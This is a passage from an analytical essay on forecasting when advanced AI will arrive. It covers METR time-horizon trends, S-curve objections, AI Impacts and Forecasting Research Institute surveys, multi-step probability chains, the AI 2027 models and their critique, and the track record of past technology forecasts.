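Alexander Chislenko raised an objection in 1998 that applies to all these curves. He thought people naturally pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because it is the hottest trend at the time, and all of history then looks like a preparation for it. He had once calculated with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He recalled that people had first watched the population explosion, and when that slowed they plotted energy use, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed.

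METR's plot has attracted a lot of attention, and ErnestScribbler notes that someone has called it "the most important chart in the world". Part of Chislenko's point is that if a hundred quantities all grow at 5 percent a year on average, with some random variation, the one that grew fastest over the last five years was probably lucky and will probably slow down.

But the trend Chislenko watched in 1998 did not peak. The fastest supercomputer is now more than a million times faster than the fastest one then. Farmer and Lafond's results also count against a strong version of his objection. They collected whatever cost records they could find, rather than the most exciting ones, and in forecasts up to 11 years ahead they found no significant tendency for progress to fall short of the trend. Chislenko gives a good reason to be suspicious of a trend chosen for being spectacular, but a weaker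 reason to expect every trend to stop soon.

Theodore Modis, a physicist turned business forecaster, argued that what looks like an exponential is usually the lower half of an S-curve, which flattens as it nears a ceiling. He fitted an S-curve to a list of major milestones from the Big Bang to the internet and concluded that the pace of change had peaked around 1990.

The lower half of an S-curve gives very little information about its ceiling. The table shows three quantities that all start at 1 and initially grow at almost the same rate.

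| Ceiling | After the time of 3 early doublings | After the time of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 1,024 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 | 506 |
| 100 | 7.5 | 91 |

After three doublings, measurement error of a few percent would hide the differences between the curves. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve to its time horizons, since small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. It has also seen no sign of a slowdown. Modis is very likely right that there is a ceiling, but a forecaster who doesn't know where it is can't use it to correct the date.

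Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, but he argues that when one stops improving, another takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes. He also argues that the physical limits of computing are too distant to matter for a long time. His history of five kinds of hardware supports the claim that new technologies replace old ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the next will be ready in time. If chips stopped improving in 2030 and their replacement took ten years to arrive, his predicted date of 2045 would become 2055.

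Knowing why a quantity is growing is often more useful than knowing the shape of its curve. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the recent pace will slow in 2026 or 2027 because of *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for succeeding. A company that uses 1 percent of its computing for this kind of training can increase it fiftyfold by moving half its computers over, but it can't repeat that increase the same way.

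A trend can also bend upwards. The AI 2027 scenario used a curve on which each doubling takes less time than the last. One reader estimated from its graph that AI would do four-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out that August, its 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, according to figures in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). To catch up, the horizon would have had to double every six or seven weeks for the rest of the year. METR had also found that an exponential fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola.

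Evidence of an upward bend is now better, at least at one company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself. If it lasts, a score that seemed four years away on the old trend is only about two years away. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. If AI is causing the acceleration, how long it lasts depends on whether AI keeps getting more useful in research, which the earlier scores can't show.

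### From test tasks to real work

Even a perfect forecast of METR's horizon wouldn't show when any particular job will be automated, as METR itself acknowledges. Its tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and vague goals. The human times it uses to measure task length are also closer to those of a new employee than to those of someone who knows the project. The date also depends on how reliable the system has to be. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, five and a half times its 80 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon would take another seven months to reach that length at the faster rate, or 16 at the slower one.

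OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures from the work of the company's own researchers, which allow a rough comparison between test tasks and real ones. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the first two, by assuming that each doubling of a task's length cuts the odds of success by the same factor.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2-to-4-hour tasks | 23 percent | 46 percent |
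| Success on 4-to-8-hour tasks | 13 percent | 35 percent |
| Implied 50 percent horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied 80 percent horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

On METR's tests, the best public model had already reached a horizon of 12 hours in February. The horizon for real research work was far shorter, although at 50 percent success it was still doubling about every five months. At that pace it would reach a working month in the spring of 2029. The 80 percent horizon barely moved and would not reach a working month until about 2041. Neither date can be trusted, because both rest on only two readings seven months apart, and the researchers may have been giving the agents different work by October.

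The technologist Ramez Naam makes a similar comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that forecasts based on METR's plot greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening, especially at 80 percent reliability. OpenAI's figures support him on the size of the gap. They also show that AI is improving quickly at real work by the 50 percent measure, so someone who accepts his criticism could still expect large changes within a few years.

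Success also varies widely by type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent when launching them. If a research project needs both, faster progress on the easier task may not bring full automation any sooner.

Some kinds of work have no trend to extend yet. In its November update, METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Forecasters can't calculate a doubling time from a success rate of zero. The rate could stay at zero for ten years or reach 50% by next summer, and predicting which will require something other than a trend line.

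## Dating by expert judgement and by steps

METR has no trend line for AI systems that design tests, because no AI-designed test has been useful yet. A forecaster can date an event that has no trend line, such as the first useful AI-designed test, by asking people who know the field or by breaking the event into steps and estimating each one.

AI researchers have long answered such questions. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a poll that Donald Michie took at a London lecture series in 1972. Most respondents thought that something like human-level machine intelligence would take at least 50 years. They were right, since nobody had built it by 2022, but "at least 50 years" is hard to get wrong because, like Brooks's "no earlier than" dates, it sets no latest date.

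### How answers become a date

The longest-running survey comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its four rounds, which began in 2016, cover people who publish at leading AI conferences, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest. The main question is about *high-level machine intelligence*, which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are told to ignore whether anyone would use the machines and to assume that nothing seriously disrupts science.

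Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, explain how they turned the 2023 answers into one date:

1. Half of the respondents say how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half give the probability for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 and 40 years away.
2. A computer fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers.
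3. The researchers average all the curves, year by year.
4. The year in which the average reaches 50 percent becomes the headline date.

The method of combining the answers affects the date. Suppose three researchers give a 95, 40 and 30 percent chance of such machines by 2045. The average is 55 percent, which puts the combined date before 2045. The median is 40 percent, which would put it after 2045. Averaging the years themselves would not give a useful date, because a few people give enormous numbers. For one question in 2023, the mean answer was about 784,000 years and the median was 70.

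*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) uses the raw answers to an AI Impacts survey to show that the wording of the question matters a great deal. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance of high-level machine intelligence gave a median answer of 20 years. Those asked for the probability 20 years ahead gave a median of 30 percent. AI Impacts had split the respondents at random, so the two groups probably held similar views.

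The fitted curves put an even chance of arrival at 2040, 17 years away, for one half of the sample and at 2057, 34 years away, for the other half. The published date of 2047 is a compromise between the two.

### Every task or every occupation

The survey also asks about the *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. The table gives the dates by which the survey forecasts a 50% chance of each event.

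| Answers collected | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Not everyone answered every question. In 2023, 1,714 people dated the automation of tasks and 774 the automation of occupations. The dates in the last row come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. AI Impacts published them only in September 2026, 21 months after people gave the answers.

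An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too. The forecast date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in the latest survey it is 56 years later.

Grace and colleagues don't know why people gave later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The questions about occupations began with truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then asked for a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that seems very hard to automate may well give a later date for automating all occupations.

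Adamczewski treated the two questions as different wordings of the same question and gave them equal weight. Using the median of the curves rather than the mean, he got a 20 percent chance by 2048, a 50 percent chance by 2073 and an 80 percent chance by 2103. He has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, but he is surely right that readers should see both sets of answers. He found seven papers that cited either date from the 2023 survey. Six gave only the earlier date, and one gave both.

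The same researchers also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that pace gives a median of 19 more years, which is close to the early date. This is not independent support for that date, because people who think the goal is near will also think their area has covered much of the distance.

### Who answers, and how they change their minds

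Most researchers invited to the surveys do not respond. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a response rate of 21 percent for the first survey. The rate fell to 15 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024. In 2024, AI Impacts also had to remove several hundred people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its sample.

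Enthusiasts don't seem to have dominated the survey. In 2023 only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. But this also means the headline date mostly averages the views of people who hadn't thought much about the question.

An earlier survey had the opposite problem. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) found that 72 of that survey's 170 respondents had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and only 29 were among the most cited researchers in AI. Oddly, the broader field now gives the same date that this group gave in 2012 and 2013.

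The date didn't move there steadily. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey that went back to some of the 2016 participants, whose combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT, the date moved 13 years earlier. A jump that large suggests that experts were surprised, because they would already have given the earlier date if they had foreseen what ChatGPT would do. They could be surprised again in either direction.

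### A panel that meets again

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, who are people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the answers from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a system must be on sale and meet two conditions:

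- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional who is better than 90 percent of colleagues, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

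The word "if" changes the date. If the chance of AGI this century is 80 percent, and half of that falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is only 40 percent. The experts put three quarters of it before 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent around 2058, assuming that it rises evenly in between. (This combines medians from separate answers, so it is only approximate.)

The event is also decided by a vote of the panel. This saves the institute from having to test a machine in every office job, but it has caused confusion before. In an earlier round, the average expert thought that 23 percent of panellists would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. This is different from a 23 percent chance of rapid progress, because an expert could be almost certain that progress will be moderate and still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid. The forum page *Introducing LEAP* records how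 the institute corrected its wording after critics, including a blogger known as titotal, pointed this out.

One of the panel's short-range forecasts soon looked too cautious. Panellists predicted the length of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, compared with a best figure of 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was just short of the median forecast, with more than seven months of the year left.

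The experts' figure implies a doubling time of about seven months, close to METR's long-run trend. If the 80 percent horizon had doubled every 89 days instead, it would have reached nearly 11 hours by the end of the year. So the median expert seems to have assumed that the faster recent pace wouldn't last. The median expert also gave an even chance of eight-hour tasks by 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028. Starting from the May figure, even the slower trend would reach eight hours by early 2027.

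This is one benchmark and one year, so it is weak evidence about 2050, but it suggests that people who expect a slowdown should say when it will start. The experts also disagree widely with one another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that a quarter of the panel put the chance of AI solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040 at about 81 percent or higher, and another quarter put it at about 30 percent or lower.

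### Multiplying the steps

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) split the arrival of transformative AGI by 2043 into ten steps instead of asking for one date. They define transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work, at scale, for less than $25 an hour. They estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps have succeeded.

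| Step, by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60 percent |
| AI learns faster than humans do | 40 percent |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16 percent |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60 percent |
| Industry builds enough chips and power plants | 46 percent |
| Regulation doesn't stop it | 70 percent |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90 percent |
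| War doesn't stop it | 70 percent |
| Pandemics don't stop it | 90 percent |
| Depressions don't stop it | 95 percent |

Multiplying the probabilities of the ten steps gives 0.4 percent. To reach 10 percent, the steps would need to average about 79 percent each. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds".

The usual mistake with such chains is to estimate each step without assuming that the earlier ones succeeded. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each of five steps has a 90 percent chance if it is easy and a 30 percent chance if it is hard. Taken alone, each step has a 60 percent chance. But each success is evidence that progress is easy, which makes the later steps more likely.

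| Step | Estimated alone | Given that earlier steps succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 percent | 60 percent |
| 2 | 60 percent | 75 percent |
| 3 | 60 percent | 84 percent |
| 4 | 60 percent | 88 percent |
| 5 | 60 percent | 89 percent |
| All five | 8 percent | 30 percent |

With ten such steps, the wrong method gives 0.6 percent and the right one 17 percent.

Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 divided Donald Trump's route to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about a 50 percent chance at each, and multiplied those chances to get 2 percent. But a candidate who survives the first four stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start.

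Forecasters do raise their estimate for a later step when a question asks them to assume that an earlier one has happened. In a pilot study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), superforecasters gave an 8 percent chance that AI would soon make six years' worth of progress in two. When asked to assume that AI had already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, they gave 18 percent. If that first step had a 30 percent chance, the chance of both would be 30 percent of 18 percent, or 5.4 percent. Using the 8 percent estimate instead would give only 2.4 percent.

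Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this problem and tried to avoid it. Some of their links even go in the opposite direction. For example, they think war and regulation become more likely as AGI gets closer, because rival countries and worried workers would react.

Their result depends more on what AI will cost. They estimate that a brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations per second, at least 10,000 times Kurzweil's figure. Someone who trusts Kurzweil's figure more might give 80 percent each to the cost step and the step about chips and power, since AI that needs less computing also needs fewer chips. Those two changes alone raise the product from 0.4 to 3.5 percent. The result also depends on the definition, because AI that met every other condition would still count as a failure if robots were clumsy, much as it would under Metaculus's model car requirement.

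The chain is useful for finding where two people disagree. Phoenix's steps towards an assembler couldn't be used this way because they had no probabilities. As a forecast, the chain is no more reliable than its least certain factor, which here could be five times too high or too low.

### Adding up the time

A chain of probabilities shows whether an event is likely by a chosen date. To date the event, a forecaster can estimate how long each step will take and add the times. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in April 2025, based its dates partly on this method.

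The key milestone in the scenario is a *superhuman coder*, which arrives in March 2027. This is an AI system that can do any coding work the best engineer at an AI company does, but faster and more cheaply. One model behind the scenario extrapolated METR's time horizon to the task length that seemed sufficient for a superhuman coder. The other started from the date when AI would master a set of research-engineering tests, then added time for each gap between those tests and real work, such as handling huge programs or working without quick feedback.

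Adding up the median times for a project's steps can greatly underestimate the median time for the whole project. Suppose there are six steps, and each takes two months with 60 percent probability and twelve months otherwise. The median for each step is two months, which adds up to a year. But typically two of the six steps will be slow, so the median for the whole project is 32 months. The *AI 2027* model avoided this mistake by drawing a random time for each gap, adding them up and repeating the process many times. This is a sound way to combine the times, but the times themselves were still mostly guesses. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, got a median of 2028 from this model, with a range that ran past 2050.

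*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, published by titotal in June 2025, mainly criticizes a few parts of the forecast, including the version of the time-horizon model in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months, wherever the horizon starts. On this curve, an AI system that can do 15-minute tasks reaches tasks of a working month in about 28 months. A system that can only do one-second tasks, which are 900 times shorter, takes about 39 months, only 11 months longer. If every doubling took 4.5 months, the gap would be 44 months.

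When a model's forecast hardly depends on what AI can do today, its date comes from the assumed shape of the curve, and titotal thought the evidence for that shape was thin. The forecasters accepted some of the criticisms and changed their model, but defended the idea that each doubling of the task horizon takes less time than the last. People who can run a one-year project can usually run a two-year project without learning much more. At some level of ability, then, the length of a task should stop mattering, and the horizon would rise very quickly. That is a decent reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but it doesn't show that the bend begins now, or that 10 percent is the right figure for how much each doubling time shrinks.

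In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland found that the measurable quantities had moved at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. The AI 2027 scenario predicted a superhuman coder 23 months after its publication. At 65 percent of that pace, it would take 35 months and arrive around March 2028. Although Kokotajlo and Lifland were assessing their own work, they deserve credit for making predictions specific enough to check.

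Evidence from late 2026 is mixed. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes that the leading companies are close to handing the execution of AI research entirely to AI. It reports that Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code Anthropic merges, and that OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for every human workday. These figures measure how much work AI does and don't show that it can do every coding task. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at about two thirds of research tasks that take a person four to eight hours.

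The scenario is closer on speed. Its best AI of late 2026 can double the pace at which algorithms improve. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, though growth in benchmark scores is a different quantity from the pace of algorithmic improvement.

The forecasters' medians have moved later and then earlier. When Kokotajlo published a scenario set in 2027, his median was 2028. The scenario was set earlier because it described the single course of events he considered most likely. By the end of 2025, his median for AI that fully automates coding was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. In April 2026, Lifland's moved to mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's to mid-2028, about where it had been a year before.

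### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can score these forecasts of AGI yet, but researchers have scored many older technology forecasts. Kahn and Wiener's *The Year 2000* listed a hundred technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century, from pocket phones to artificial moons that would light large areas at night. Richard Albright's *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002) reported that a panel of judges found about 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication correct, but fewer than half in every other field. Many entries were vague enough for two judges to disagree, and "very likely" does not specify a probability to check the results against.

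Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used a broader sample in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. They took several hundred forecasts from government, industry and other documents, and checked whether and when each predicted event had happened. Only two of the nine features they examined clearly affected accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate if they looked less far ahead, and if they used quantitative methods such as trend extrapolation.

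Forecasts based on expert judgement had the largest share of events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods were better at dating them. The first finding fits the history of nanotechnology badly, since the assembler that experts forecast hasn't appeared, but the second is a sensible warning about surveys that ask for a year. Forecasters were also about as likely to set a date too late as too early. The study's weak point is that Fye and colleagues often had to interpret loosely worded forecasts, especially those from governments, before they could score them.

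Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon* (2018). They collected predictions from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and asked experts to judge how far each had come true. The predictions were quite accurate overall, and much more accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those with physical effects, such as new weapons. But the experts judged them before 2020 and saw only unclassified material. Kott and Perconti both worked for the US Army's research laboratory, which has an interest in showing that such forecasts are worth paying for.

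Science-fiction writers are an interesting comparison because they had little or no method. In 2022 Arb Research, a small consultancy, scored several hundred predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for Karnofsky. Leaving out ambiguous cases and near misses, 44 percent of Asimov's predictions were correct, 47 percent of Clarke's and 24 percent of Heinlein's. The scoring didn't measure how hard the predictions were, so it's unclear whether 47 percent is good. The sample is also limited to three writers who became famous partly for seeming to foresee things.

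How accurate Kurzweil's predictions appear depends heavily on who rates them. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and rated 86 percent of them entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, divided the same book's predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate them. They rated about 42 percent true or weakly true. When volunteers later rated 105 statements about 2019, the share fell to about a quarter.

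The volunteers had no reputation at stake, so their ratings are the better guide, although they often disagreed with each other. The fall from 42 percent to a quarter is consistent with the finding that longer forecasts do worse. It is weaker evidence than it would be if the 277 statements were independent, because many of them depend on the same few assumptions. If speech recognition arrives late, for example, every statement about people talking to their computers fails.

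Forecasts about computing did better than the rest in three of these studies (Albright, Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti). Albright attributed this to the long, steady fall in the cost of computing. That should make a forecast about chips more credible than one about assemblers. AGI is harder to place because it runs on chips, but many of the steps in the tables above are about robots, laws and wars.

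### Just within one's own lifetime

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and more than a third of those put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when the forecast was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts.

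That last finding was a mistake. Grace noticed in 2016 that the public data didn't record who was an expert, and traced the comparison to a spreadsheet error. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. So the paper hadn't tested whether the experts were any better. Their collection has another weakness, since people who expect AI soon are more likely to publish a date than people who expect it in 300 years.

They also tested a popular suspicion about forecasters' motives, known as the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict a wonderful future technology will arrive just before they expect to die. The writer Kevin Kelly based the law on an observation by Pattie Maes of MIT, who had noticed that colleagues who hoped to upload their minds into computers tended to predict the technology would arrive around their own seventieth birthdays.

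If the law were true of AI, forecasters would tend to predict that it will arrive shortly before they die. A 30-year-old with 50 years left would say "in about 45 years", and a 60-year-old with 20 years left would say "in about 15". Armstrong and Sotala estimated how long each forecaster had left to live and compared it with the forecast. The differences varied widely and did not cluster just before the expected date of death. Forecasters of all ages favoured 15 to 25 years, which can look like wishful thinking when the forecaster is 60.
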